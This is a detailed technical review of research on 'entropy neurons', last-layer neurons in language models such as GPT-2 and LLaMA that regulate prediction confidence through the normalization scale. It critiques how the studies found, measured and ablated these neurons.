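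In a real model, the weakest directions can also carry information about particular tokens. Xu replaced the part of one text's final stream that lies along the weakest 5% of directions with the same part from a second text. The texts were chosen so that the model's top prediction for the second was its second choice for the first. With the scale fixed, the replacement shifted the odds towards the second text's top prediction more than random replacements of the same length did, in almost every model. But 5% is 205 directions in Llama-3.1-8B, while Stolfo and colleagues count only 40 directions in the null space of LLaMA2 7B, which has a stream of the same width. Some of the directions that carry this information may therefore lie outside the null space.

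One unread direction would be enough to control the temperature. With several, the neurons combine differently, because writes in perpendicular directions can't cancel each other, but they can still only change the temperature. So the need to regulate confidence doesn't explain why GPT-2 small has about a dozen unread directions.

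## How were entropy neurons found and tested?

Researchers noticed these neurons' unusual weights before they connected the neurons with confidence. In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) presented a tool that draws a GPT model's computation as a graph. While browsing graphs from GPT-2 medium, they saw that some MLP neurons seemed to be active on every input. They checked this on 100 prompts from a set of factual statements such as "The capital of Norway is". In each of the last six layers, at least one neuron ranked among the layer's 100 most active, out of 4,096, more than 85% of the time.

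These neurons had exceptionally long output vectors. Katz and Belinkov used the logit lens to see which tokens they favoured. This method passes a single vector through the final LayerNorm, the unembedding and softmax as if it were the whole residual stream. The resulting distributions were closer to uniform than those of other neurons, which suggested that these neurons hardly change the final probabilities. Katz and Belinkov guessed that the neurons act as regularizers, or as a bias that adds roughly the same vector to the stream every time.

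They measured the entropy of a neuron's own token distribution and did not test how the neurons affect the model's prediction. The logit lens could not have shown an effect on the scale s, because it normalizes the neuron's output vector by itself. This discards the vector's length, through which an entropy neuron raises s.

In each of the six layers, at least one of these neurons favoured function words, possibly because of the final LayerNorm's bias. If a vector has little effect on the logits after unembedding, the lens's output is close to softmax(b), which favours common words in GPT-2 small.

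### An intervention on one neuron

Gurnee and colleagues came across such neurons independently while looking for neurons that fire on the same inputs in different training runs of the same model. They compared five replications of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, each trained from a different random starting point. Over 100 million tokens, only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one GPT-2 medium model passed their threshold for having counterparts in the others.

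Researchers found the entropy neuron by examining the model's weights. They ranked neurons by weight norm, expecting the largest to be important, but most of these just fired on the token that marks the beginning of a text. The neuron with the 15th-largest norm, number 945 in layer 23 (the last layer), affected the logits of different tokens more evenly than any other neuron in the model did.

To find out what neuron 945 did, Gurnee and colleagues fixed its activation at various values and ran the rest of the model. They did the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher activations of neuron 945 greatly increased the final normalization scale and raised the entropy, while the rank of the true next token stayed mostly the same. The loss rose when the model had been underconfident and fell when it had been overconfident. They repeated the experiment on the anti-entropy neuron,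 number 2882 in layer 22, and found a pair of opposed neurons with even larger effects in a GPT-2 small replication.

The comparison with random neurons is weaker than it looks because Gurnee and colleagues excluded neurons in the top tenth by norm and in the bottom tenth by variance of logit effect. At the same activation, the comparison neurons wrote shorter vectors, so we would expect them to raise the scale less regardless of direction. Neurons with long output vectors and an ordinary effect on the logits would have been a better control, because they should also raise the scale but would reorder the tokens.

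The anti-entropy neuron is in the second-to-last layer, so part of its effect may pass through the attention heads and MLP neurons of the last layer, layer 23.

An experimenter can also set a neuron to activation values it rarely reaches on ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment did not show that the model uses these neurons as a general way of expressing uncertainty.

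### The clue from weight decay

Gurnee and colleagues looked at large weights first because training with weight decay makes them costly. In its simplest form, weight decay adds (λ/2)|w|² to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each step of gradient descent then changes a weight vector w to

w − η ∇L − η λ w

where η is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to w. If w has no effect on the predictions, ∇L is zero and every step multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, for example, w halves about every 23,000 steps.

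A vector can stay long only if the gradient keeps lengthening it. The two forces balance when −∇L = λw. Taking the dot product with w gives

−w · ∇L = λ |w|²

The left side is the rate at which the prediction loss falls as w is scaled up. At the balance point, this rate must therefore be four times as high for a vector twice as long.

A last-layer neuron can affect the prediction only through the unembedding matrix W or the normalization scale s. If training keeps the neuron's output vector long even though it has little effect through W, the neuron is probably useful because it changes s. Stolfo and colleagues reached their hypothesis this way and then tested it.

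The reasoning assumes that training has come close to the balance point. If a neuron was useful early on and then lost its function, its weights could still be large when training stopped. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that some neurons in a different group, the many that seem to duplicate one another, may be remnants from earlier in training. Many neurons that fire on the first token also have large norms, so a large norm isn't specific to entropy neurons.

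### LogitVar

To find neurons with little direct effect on the logits, Stolfo and colleagues used a measure called LogitVar, based on the heuristic of Gurnee and colleagues:

LogitVar(w_out) = Var_i [ W_i · w_out / (|W_i| |w_out|) ]

Here W_i is the unembedding vector of token i. The expression in brackets is the cosine between that vector and the neuron's output vector, and the variance is taken over all tokens in the vocabulary. If three tokens have cosines of 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, LogitVar is 0.047. If all three cosines are 0.1, LogitVar is zero.

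A low LogitVar means that the neuron changes all the logits by nearly the same amount, which has little effect on the softmax output. Equal cosines give equal changes only if the token vectors have equal lengths. But Stolfo and colleagues centre the unembedding first, so the changes sum to zero. The cosines can then be equal only if they are all zero, so a LogitVar near zero means that the unembedding maps the neuron's output direction to almost nothing.

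A randomly oriented vector has a LogitVar of about 1/d, or 0.0013 in GPT-2 small. This is also the chance level of C², the square of Wang's coupling coefficient. LogitVar and C² are identical when the unembedding is centred and all token vectors have the same length. Unlike ρ, the share of a neuron's output that lies in the effective null space, LogitVar doesn't depend on where the null space begins.

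LogitVar gives every token equal weight, so it can miss an effect on just a few tokens. If a neuron's output vector has a cosine of 0.3 with ten token vectors, those ten add less than 0.00002 to its LogitVar. A neuron with a low LogitVar might therefore still affect the choice between two leading tokens. To find neurons that promote a small set of tokens, Gurnee and colleagues instead used kurtosis, which is much more sensitive to a few extreme values.

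LogitVar also does not depend on the norm of w_out, so a neuron that writes almost nothing can have a low LogitVar. Stolfo and colleagues therefore looked for neurons with a low LogitVar and a high w_out norm. They plotted both values for the last layer of GPT-2 small and selected six neurons: 584, 1611, 2123, 2378, 2870 and 2910.

### Freezing the scale

Stolfo and colleagues then tested whether these neurons act through the final LayerNorm. They used mediation analysis, which divides the effect of an intervention according to the route it takes. In this case the intervention is mean ablation, which changes the stream from x to x′ and the scale from s to s′. If loss(x, s) is the loss that results from the logits W x / s + b, the two effects they compared are

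TE = E | loss(x′, s′) − loss(x, s) |

DE = E | loss(x′, s) − loss(x, s) |

where E is the average over tokens. TE, the total effect, is the average size of the full effect. DE, which they call the direct effect, is the average size of the frozen-scale effect. Only the division is frozen in DE. LayerNorm still subtracts the mean of the altered stream.

Suppose an ideal entropy neuron has a mean activation of zero and has doubled the temperature, giving three tokens logits of 3, 2 and 1. Ablating the neuron and recomputing the normalization scale returns the logits to 6, 4 and 2. If the first token is correct, the loss falls from 0.41 to 0.14 nats. If the scale is frozen instead, ablation leaves the logits and the loss unchanged. For an ordinary neuron that raises one token's logit by adding a small vector to the residual stream, ablation changes the loss by nearly the same amount whether the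 scale is recomputed or frozen.

Stolfo and colleagues compared the six selected neurons with 100 randomly chosen neurons on 100 sequences of 256 tokens from C4, a corpus of web text. The total and direct effects of the random neurons did not differ significantly. The entropy neurons had a substantially larger total effect than direct effect, and for some of them the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

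Excluding outliers, ablating one of these neurons typically changes the loss on a token by a few hundredths of a nat at most. This is small compared with GPT-2 small's average loss, which was about 3 nats in the tests by Kobayashi and colleagues. The published box plots omit outliers, but the averages TE and DE include them. The outliers matter because a neuron that reduces the model's confidence should have its largest effects on the rare tokens where the model is confident and wrong.

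Mean ablation can't show whether Katz and Belinkov's guess was right, because it leaves a neuron's constant contribution in place. It does show that variation in the entropy neurons' activations affects the loss, but the neurons could also contribute a useful constant.

### What 1 − DE/TE can hide

Stolfo and colleagues use 1 − DE/TE to measure how much of a neuron's effect depends on the scale. The value is 1 when freezing the scale removes the whole effect and 0 when freezing doesn't change the effect's average size. It isn't a true fraction, though it is often read as the fraction of the effect that passes through LayerNorm.

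On a single token, we can split the full change in loss into the change with the scale frozen and a remainder due to the scale. These add up as long as they keep their signs. TE and DE use absolute values, which don't add up when the two parts have opposite signs. The following made-up cases show what happens on a single token:

| Change with the scale frozen | Remainder due to the scale | Full change | 1 − DE/TE |
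|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.04 | +0.04 | 1 |
| +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.04 | 0.75 |
| −0.01 | +0.03 | +0.02 | 0.5 |
| +0.02 | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0 |
| +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.01 | −2 |

In the second and third cases, the scale contributes the same amount, but the measure has different values. In the fourth, the scale turns an increase in loss into an equally large decrease, and the measure is 0. Averaging over many tokens mixes such cases, so a value of 0.8 doesn't mean that exactly 80% of the effect passes through the scale.

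Stolfo and colleagues use a similar ratio for token frequency neurons, which shift predictions towards or away from the overall frequencies of words. The ratio is clearly negative for some neurons, and the paper attributes this to two routes that counteract each other.

Dividing by TE can also give high scores to neurons that barely affect the model's output. For example, a neuron with a total effect of 0.0001 nats and a direct effect of 0.00001 nats scores 0.9. The ratio is unstable for such neurons, since a tiny error in either effect can change it a lot.

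Stolfo and colleagues had reason to prefer the ratio to the indirect effect, which measures only the change in scale, because they wanted neurons with little direct effect. A neuron that strongly boosts one token may also write a long vector, which would make both its direct and indirect effects large. Reporting the total effect (TE) next to the ratio would show whether a neuron with a high ratio has much effect on the output.

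TE also can't show whether a neuron improves predictions, because it averages absolute changes in loss. If ablating one neuron lowers the loss by 0.02 on every token and ablating another raises it by the same amount, both have the same TE. The signed average would distinguish them.

Baroni and colleagues later ablated the three strongest confidence neurons in GPT-2 medium together, which lowered average entropy by more than 3% but changed average loss by only 0.1%. The loss on individual tokens may have changed more, because hedging raises it on some tokens and lowers it on others, and these effects partly cancel out in the average.

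In a version of the model without LayerNorm's division, where the scale is constant, the same ablation made no measurable difference to average entropy or loss. It still had an effect in the comparison model that kept LayerNorm, though a weaker one. These results support the mechanism without relying on the ratio.

### Selecting the neurons by hand

Stolfo and colleagues chose the six neurons for their low LogitVar and high norm, so much of the difference between these and the random neurons follows from the selection. A low LogitVar nearly guarantees a small direct effect, and a high-norm output vector makes a large change in the normalization scale more likely. A last-layer neuron can affect the output only directly or through that scale.

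The most informative part of the result is that the six neurons had a non-negligible total effect. Their activations varied enough from their means on ordinary text, and the vectors they wrote were long enough relative to the rest of the residual stream, to affect the output. Two further control groups would show which property matters: neurons with long output vectors and ordinary LogitVar, and neurons with low LogitVar and output vectors of ordinary length.

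Six selected examples also can't show how common such neurons are, or whether the pattern holds for neurons with less extreme weights. Stolfo and colleagues partly addressed this by calculating ρ and 1 − DE/TE for every neuron in GPT-2 small's last layer. The neurons with the highest ρ also had the highest 1 − DE/TE, so the pattern doesn't depend on which six neurons were chosen. The two measures aren't independent, though, because a high ρ implies a small direct effect.

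Stolfo and colleagues' original selection is hard to reproduce exactly because they describe the neurons as having particularly low variance and substantial norm without giving cutoffs. Tighidet and colleagues describe them as the six with the lowest effect on logit variance, leaving out the norm. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) uses explicit cutoffs. It takes the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weight norms, then keeps the ten with the lowest LogitVar.

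Anyone can apply this rule to a new model and get the same ten neurons. But it always returns ten, even if the model has no entropy neurons, because it ranks neurons without measuring their effects. Also requiring minimum values for total effect and 1 − DE/TE would remove neurons that have the right weights but little influence on the output.

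## How widely do entropy neurons recur across models?

Neurons with the weights of an entropy neuron appear in all six model families in the table below. The evidence that they act through the normalization scale comes mostly from Stolfo and colleagues, who in 2024 froze the scale in seven models. Two papers from 2025 extended the search to newer models but did not repeat this test.

| Model | Study | What the study did | Share of effect through the scale |
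|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Stolfo and colleagues | Froze the scale | About 80% |
| GPT-2 Medium | Stolfo and colleagues | Froze the scale | No figure given |
| Pythia 410M and 1B | Stolfo and colleagues | Froze the scale | 30–40% |
| Phi-2 | Stolfo and colleagues | Froze the scale | About 80% |
| Gemma 2B | Stolfo and colleagues | Froze the scale | 30–40% |
| LLaMA2 7B | Stolfo and colleagues | Froze the scale | About 80% |
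| Phi-1.5 | Tighidet and colleagues | Ablated 12 neurons together | Not measured |
| Pythia-1.4B | Tighidet and colleagues | Ablated about 9 neurons together | Not measured |
| Mistral-7B | Tighidet and colleagues | Ablated about 14 neurons together | Not measured |
| Llama-3-8B | Tighidet and colleagues | Ablated about 10 neurons together | Not measured |
| Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 | *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* | Compared the weights of 10 neurons before and after post-training | Not measured |

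None of the models that these studies examined for entropy neurons has more than 8 billion parameters, and the newest, Llama-3.1-8B, dates from 2024. None is a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces an MLP layer with several smaller MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. An entropy neuron inside one expert could act only on the tokens sent to that expert, so such a model might need a copy in each expert, or it might regulate confidence somewhere else.

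### How much of the effect passes through the scale

For models other than GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues defined the effective null space as the 1% of directions with the least effect on the unembedding's output. In each of these models, a small group of last-layer neurons wrote mostly into that space. The clearest evidence comes from LLaMA2 7B, where they mean-ablated last-layer neurons on 4,000 tokens. Ablating the neurons whose effects depended most on the normalization scale changed the output entropy but seldom changed the top-ranked token.

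The split between 80% and 30–40% doesn't follow any obvious difference between the models. Size doesn't explain it, because the smallest and largest of the seven, GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B, are both at about 80%. The type of normalization doesn't either, because LLaMA2 and Gemma use RMSNorm, GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, and each pair has one model in each group. Sharing one matrix between the input and output embeddings doesn't explain the split by itself, because GPT-2 and Gemma do this, LLaMA2 and Pythia don't, and each of these pairs also has one model in each group.

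Stolfo and colleagues suggest that architecture and training settings may be responsible, but they tested this only with one comparison of models with and without dropout. Another possible explanation is that the weakest 1% of directions is weaker in some models than in others. Xu found that Pythia's singular values decline smoothly, with no sharp drop near the end, so a Pythia neuron could write almost entirely into the weakest 1% and still move the logits. But Xu found a similar decline in Llama models, which counts somewhat against this explanation, since LLaMA2 7B is in the 80% group. Comparing the singular values in the weakest 1% with the median singular value in all seven models would be an easy check.

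The percentages are also hard to compare because they are calculated as 1 − DE/TE, which falls when a neuron's direct effect opposes its effect through the scale. They therefore don't show that normalization affects confidence less in Pythia than in GPT-2, though they do show that freezing the scale leaves most of the effect in place in Pythia and Gemma. If an entropy neuron must act mainly through the scale, it is doubtful whether the neurons in those two families qualify.

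The amount of text also differed, with 100 sequences of 256 tokens for GPT-2 Small and only 30 for LLaMA2 7B and Gemma 2B. This difference can't easily explain the split, because LLaMA2 7B and Gemma 2B fall on opposite sides of it.

### Short output vectors in Llama-3-8B

The original search started from neurons with long output vectors. Tighidet and colleagues instead selected neurons with low LogitVar and high ρ, regardless of vector length. The selected neurons had long output vectors in GPT-2 Small, as expected, but in Llama-3-8B they tended to have shorter ones than the other neurons in the layer, so the original search would miss them.

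A short output vector need not mean a weak effect. What raises the scale is the length of the write, |n| |w_out|, so a neuron with a norm of 1 and an activation of 4 writes as much as one with a norm of 4 and an activation of 1. The design of Llama-3-8B's neurons makes the norm even less informative. Each has two input vectors, g and u, and its activation is

n = Swish(g · x) (u · x)

where Swish is a fixed nonlinear function and x is the normalized stream. Doubling u and halving w_out leaves everything the neuron writes unchanged. Weight decay favours similar lengths for the two vectors, so training doesn't choose between these versions at random, but the norm of w_out still reflects more than the neuron's importance.

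The short vectors weaken the case that these neurons are useful. In GPT-2, a long output vector with little direct effect needed an explanation, because weight decay should have shrunk it. But a short vector in directions that the unembedding maps close to zero is what weight decay would produce if the neuron did almost nothing.

Tighidet and colleagues found that ablating the neurons in Llama-3-8B changed some of the model's answers in a test of context copying. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the top-ranked token. Llama-3-8B has RMSNorm and no output bias, so a change in scale can't alter which logit is largest. The ablation must therefore have changed those answers through a direct effect on the logits. The same neurons may also regulate confidence through the scale, but testing this would require a separate measurement.

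### What each definition lets in

The studies use "entropy neuron" for groups of neurons that only partly coincide. Each way of choosing them has its own likely errors:

| Rule | Neurons it can miss | Neurons it can wrongly include |
|---|---|---|
| Large norm and low LogitVar | Those with short output vectors and large activations | Those that rarely fire or always fire equally strongly |
| Low LogitVar and high ρ | Those that write into weakly read directions just outside the chosen null space | Those that write too little to change the scale |
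| High 1 − DE/TE | Those whose direct effect and effect through the scale often oppose each other | Those with almost no effect of either kind |
| Large average change in entropy when ablated | Those that raise entropy on some tokens and lower it on others | Those that change entropy through the logits |

The first two rules use only weights, so they describe what a neuron could do if it fired strongly enough. If a neuron writes entirely into unread directions but its activation is 3 on every token, it adds the same vector each time and mean ablation changes nothing. If the activation instead varied between 0 and 6, the same weights could produce a different temperature for each prediction.

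A high ρ doesn't guarantee a small direct effect either. ρ counts every direction in the chosen null space equally, and in Xu's experiments, changing the least-read directions still shifted the odds between leading tokens. This matters most for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. For these models, Tighidet and colleagues used a null space more than twice as large as the one Stolfo and colleagues used for LLaMA2 7B, although all three models have residual streams of the same width.

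### Before and after post-training

Companies usually give a language model further training, called post-training, so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Post-training also changes the model's confidence, often making it overconfident. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* examines whether entropy neurons are responsible.

The study used its rule of large norm and low LogitVar to choose ten neurons in each model. It compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and, in two families, with versions that had only been fine-tuned on example answers. Between 8 and 10 of the ten neurons were the same in each pair:

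| Base model | Compared with | Neurons in common, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned version | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Version fine-tuned on examples | 10 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Instruction-tuned version | 9 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Version fine-tuned on examples | 8 |
| Llama-2-7B | Instruction-tuned version | 9 |

For the shared neurons, the study also compared the ratio of the norm to the absolute value of the logarithm of LogitVar. This ratio averaged 0.088, and it differed between the versions of each model by less than 2% of that average. Because the neurons and their weights were nearly the same across versions, the study concludes that entropy neurons can't explain the change in confidence.

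This conclusion is too strong. The comparison shows that post-training left the neurons' output vectors almost unchanged, but a neuron's effect also depends on its activation, which earlier layers determine. If a neuron wrote a vector as long as the readable part of the stream before post-training and one half that length afterward, the temperature it produces would fall from 1.41 to 1.12 with the same output weights. That would make the model more confident, as post-training often does.

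The high overlap is also not very informative, because post-training usually changes weights only slightly, so almost any ranking by weights would return similar neurons before and after. The ratio can hide a real change, because a longer output vector and a lower LogitVar both make an entropy neuron stronger, but the first raises the ratio and the second lowers it.

The study may also have picked the wrong neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. It discarded the three quarters of the layer's neurons with the smallest norms, and the Llama-3-8B result suggests that some candidates would be among them. A much more direct test would be to run the base and post-trained models on the same text, record the activations, and ablate the neurons both with the normalization scale free to change and with it frozen.

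### Other places where confidence changes

Even in the last layer, some neurons change confidence without relying on the normalization scale, such as the token frequency neurons that Stolfo and colleagues found. Adding a small multiple of the logarithm of each token's frequency in the training text to the logits flattens predictions fairly well on average, though no fixed pattern flattens every prediction. Adding c times this logarithm multiplies each token's probability by its frequency to the power c, before rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. With c = 0.1, if one token is 1,000 times as common as another, its odds relative to the other token double.

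To find these neurons, Stolfo and colleagues ablated each neuron and then restored the part of the logits that lies along the frequency pattern. Restoring that part removed up to about 60% of a neuron's effect on the loss in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B. In Pythia 1B, some of these neurons changed the distance between the model's predictions and the word frequencies about as much as entropy neurons did, while in GPT-2 Small the entropy neurons had a much larger effect. Pythia may therefore rely more on frequency and less on the scale, although two models are too few to establish this.

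When the activation of neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M rises, it suppresses common words, and this moves the model's predictions closer to the word frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model, on average, predicts common words even more often than their frequency warrants.

Other work finds that confidence changes over several layers. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, asked instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether news articles were real or fake. They applied the logit lens to the whole residual stream after every layer and measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across predictions grouped by confidence. In the two 32-layer models, the answer emerged at around layer 22. In all three models and on all three sets of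 articles, confidence rose above accuracy after the answer emerged, and the final layers lowered it again. Singh and colleagues report that Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration across layers*, had already found a similar late correction on multiple-choice benchmarks.

The correction worked better on some tasks than others. LLaMA-3-8B ended with a calibration error of 0.016 on one set of articles but 0.173 on a harder one. When the articles were rewritten in the style of other publications, accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original value, while confidence stayed high. So the late layers don't always lower confidence when the model is likely to be wrong.

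A correction spread over several layers can't come from the last MLP layer alone, but it could still work through normalization. The logit lens divides the residual stream by its scale at each layer. If a late attention head or MLP layer writes a long vector into directions that have little direct effect on the logits, the lens shows lower confidence from that layer on. Singh and colleagues did not separate this effect from direct changes to the logits. Repeating their measurement with the scale fixed at the previous layer's value would separate the two.

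Information about likely errors is available even earlier in the model. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) trained small networks on the residual streams of three 7-billion-parameter models to predict how far each answer's probability was from its ideal value, 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. Adjusting the probabilities with these predictions halved the calibration error on average. In DeepSeek-7B-Chat, layers 17 to 21 gave the best results.

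Miao and colleagues found that the middle layers hold information that could improve the model's confidence, and this information seems to be spread out. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activity into many features, with only a few active at once, and removed 300 of these features one at a time. Each removal changed the calibration error by about 0.01 percentage points on average. The features did not come from a search for entropy neurons, so the result doesn't show that those neurons are unimportant. The experiment also doesn't show that later layers use the information, because the correction to the model's confidence took place outside the model.

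## When do entropy neurons act, and what does the model gain?

An entropy neuron improves predictions only if it fires more strongly where the model would otherwise be overconfident. To see when this happens, Stolfo and colleagues studied one of the strongest of the six entropy neurons they selected, neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small.

### Hedging on ordinary text

They clipped the neuron by resetting its activation to its mean whenever it rose above the mean, and left lower activations unchanged. Unlike mean ablation, this removes only the extra amount the neuron writes when it fires strongly.

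On web text, clipping slightly lowered the loss where the model's prediction was correct, and raised it where the model was confidently wrong. In one passage, after the token "Mes", GPT-2 small confidently predicts "otherapy" (forming "Mesotherapy"), but the text continues differently. Neuron 2378 fires here and reduces the loss. GPT-2 small would be unlikely to predict "otherapy" unless the passage had already mentioned mesotherapy, so the wrong prediction probably came from copying an earlier word.

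The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B, number 3228 in its last layer, behaves the same way. Clipping it lowered the entropy, reduced the loss on correct predictions and increased the loss on incorrect ones.

These results show that both neurons reduce the model's confidence, but not whether they do so at the right times. Any rise in temperature raises the loss slightly on correct predictions and lowers it more on confident errors, so a neuron that fired at random would produce the same pattern. A stronger test would shuffle the neuron's activations among tokens, which changes their timing but keeps the average reduction in confidence the same. A rise in average loss after shuffling would show that the timing matters.

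### Repeated text

Names and phrases often recur in a text, and a model can predict the rest of a repeated phrase by copying, which researchers call induction. If A was followed by B earlier and A appears again, attention heads called induction heads attend from the new A to the old B and raise B's logit.

Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages of web text to make 200-token sequences. GPT-2 small's loss and entropy both fell sharply in the second half, and the average activation of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. In GPT-2 small and LLaMA2 7B, entropy neurons were among the last-layer neurons whose activations changed most.

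They then clipped each neuron on the second pass to its average from the first. Clipping neuron 2378 lowered the entropy by up to 70%. The entropy was already low by then, so the absolute change is smaller than the percentage suggests. For example, a fall from 0.5 to 0.15 nats is a 70% drop. Clipping neuron 584 or 2123 slightly raised the entropy instead, so these two seem to make the model more confident on repeated text. They could do this by cancelling unread content already in the residual stream.

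In these artificial sequences, copying always gives the right token, so lowering confidence in the copy only increases the loss. In ordinary text, a repeat eventually ends, and copying then gives the wrong token. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the model gives the copied one a probability of 99.9%. A temperature of 1.5 lowers this to 99%. The change raises the loss by 0.009 nats each time copying is right and lowers it by 2.3 nats when copying is wrong, so it reduces the total loss if repeats last fewer than about 250 tokens on average.

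The effect was weaker in ordinary text. In 1,000 web passages that contained the same run of six tokens twice, neuron 2378 again had the largest effect, but clipping it lowered the entropy by at most 20%.

Neuron 2870 seems to have a narrower role. It fires strongly only on the first few tokens of a repeat, when the model has little evidence that the repeat will continue. For example, if a text mentions "Mr. Smith" and later repeats "Mr.", the next name may not be Smith.

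### From induction heads to the neuron

Idle attention heads often attend to the first token, so Stolfo and colleagues switched off GPT-2 small's three strongest induction heads by forcing all of their attention onto that token. These heads were L5H1 (layer 5, head 1), L5H5 and L6H9. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) also lists L5H5 and L6H9 as induction heads.

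The induction heads cause neuron 2378 to fire more on the repeat. Switching off L5H1 alone lowered the neuron's average activation there from about 9 to about 4. Switching off L5H5 or L6H9 alone made little difference, but switching off all three brought the activation close to its level on the first pass. Switching off other heads from layers 5 and 6 had little effect.

Most of this influence is indirect. The study measured direct influence as the dot product between each component's normalized output and the neuron's input vector. The induction heads contributed strongly to neuron 2870, but not to the other five. Their direct contribution to neurons that fire more during induction was often negative. Head 8 of layer 11 and the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 had strong direct effects, so they may turn the induction heads' output into a signal that makes the neuron fire.

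That signal seems to be mostly about whether the text is repeating, and only slightly about which token comes next. Replacing L5H1's output with its average over the second pass removed the information about particular tokens, but neuron 2378's activation fell only from about 9 to about 8. Adding the same average output on the first pass hardly raised the activation, so the signal isn't enough by itself to activate the neuron. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that later components may also need input from heads that detect duplicate tokens.

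The neuron might instead respond to the model's confidence, whatever the cause. Switching off induction heads lowers the model's confidence in the next token, while the other heads can still copy when L5H1's output is averaged. To separate the two explanations, we could measure the neuron's activation on equally confident predictions that involve no repetition, such as the last word of a familiar idiom.

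### Answers taken from a supplied text

In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) tested the same link in models that answer questions from a supplied passage. They selected correct answers on which the induction heads were especially active, then mean-ablated the five strongest of these heads. This reduced entropy neuron activations in all three models, while ablating five random heads hardly changed them. Ablating the induction heads also raised the output entropy, and ablating 30 entropy neurons lowered it. So induction heads make the model more confident overall, and entropy neurons appear to undo part of that.

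This could cause errors in systems that treat high entropy as a sign of a false answer, because a correctly copied answer might look uncertain. Kuleshova and colleagues therefore multiply the entropy by a measure of how inactive the induction heads are. On a set of mostly short answers, this hardly helped. In five of six models, the score for detecting false answers was within 0.01 of the score for average entropy alone, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The correction helped more with longer answers.

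Even that improvement doesn't show that entropy neurons cause false alarms, because induction heads are more active on correct answers anyway. A direct test would be to ablate the entropy neurons and see whether entropy then detects errors better. The study also selected entropy neurons by LogitVar alone and did not freeze the normalization scale, so we don't know how much of the neurons' effect depends on that scale.

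### Hedging towards word frequencies

Token frequency neurons change confidence by adding a positive or negative multiple of each token's log frequency to the logits, without requiring a change in the normalization scale. Stolfo and colleagues found that when Pythia 410M is less certain, its predictions tend to be closer to overall token frequencies.

The experiments on these neurons did not hold the normalization scale fixed. In GPT-2 small, the two kinds of hedging are hard to separate because entropy neurons also pull the prediction towards word frequencies, as a result of the final bias that Kobayashi and colleagues studied. This may be why they changed the prediction's distance from word frequencies more than the model's token frequency neurons did.

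Neuron 417 in Pythia 410M has opposite effects on different kinds of text. Its activity raises the entropy on ordinary text, but on repeated sequences the entropy rises when the neuron is clipped, so its activity there must be making the model more confident. Stolfo and colleagues report both results without reconciling them.

The neuron suppresses common tokens, which could explain both. If it lowers a common token's logit by 1, a rare token that led the common one by 2 rises in probability from 0.88 to 0.95. If the common token led by 2 instead, its probability falls from 0.88 to 0.73. So the neuron would increase confidence when the copied token is rare and already in the lead. Raising the normalization scale, with no bias involved, would lower confidence in both cases.

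*Emergent Specialization* (2025) studies how last-layer neurons come to specialize in rare tokens during training. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) reports that such neurons are scattered but fire in a coordinated way.

### Do entropy neurons restrain copying?

If entropy neurons lower confidence when a model copies, they might also stop it from copying. Tighidet and colleagues tested this in 2025, building prompts with the method from *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024). Each prompt contradicts what the model would normally say and then repeats the start of the sentence, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of".

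An answer of "Italy" counts as contextual. The answer the model gives without the misleading sentence counts as remembered, whether or not it is true. Any other answer counts as undefined. The study mean-ablated a small group of entropy neurons in each model and compared the effect with that of ablating 100 random groups of the same size from the same layer. The table shows the average for the random groups in brackets, and the last column gives the percentage of random groups whose ablation changed fewer answers in total than ablating the entropy neurons did.

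| Model | Undefined answers that became contextual | Remembered answers that became contextual | All answers that changed type | Rank against random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) | 1.0% | 99 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) | 0.5% | 99 |
| GPT-2 | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) | 0.3% | 98 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) | 0.1% | 92.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) | 0.5% | 91 |

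Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from context, but their results support only a weaker claim. If the neurons protected remembered answers from a misleading context, ablating them should turn many of those answers into contextual ones. In Phi-1.5, this happened to only 0.4% of remembered answers, compared with 0.2% when random neurons were ablated. In GPT-2, Llama-3-8B and Pythia-1.4B, it happened less often than with random neurons. Mistral-7B did show the expected change, but none of its undefined answers became contextual.

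Most of the evidence therefore comes from undefined answers, which are varied. For example, after a prompt that places the capital of Harney County in Taiwan, Llama-3-8B answers "Burns", the correct county seat. The study counts this as undefined because the model answered "Oregon" without the misleading sentence. Ablation also turned 3.1% of Llama-3-8B's undefined answers into remembered ones, compared with 0.1% for random groups. So in that model, ablation made undefined answers more likely to change in general, not only to copied answers.

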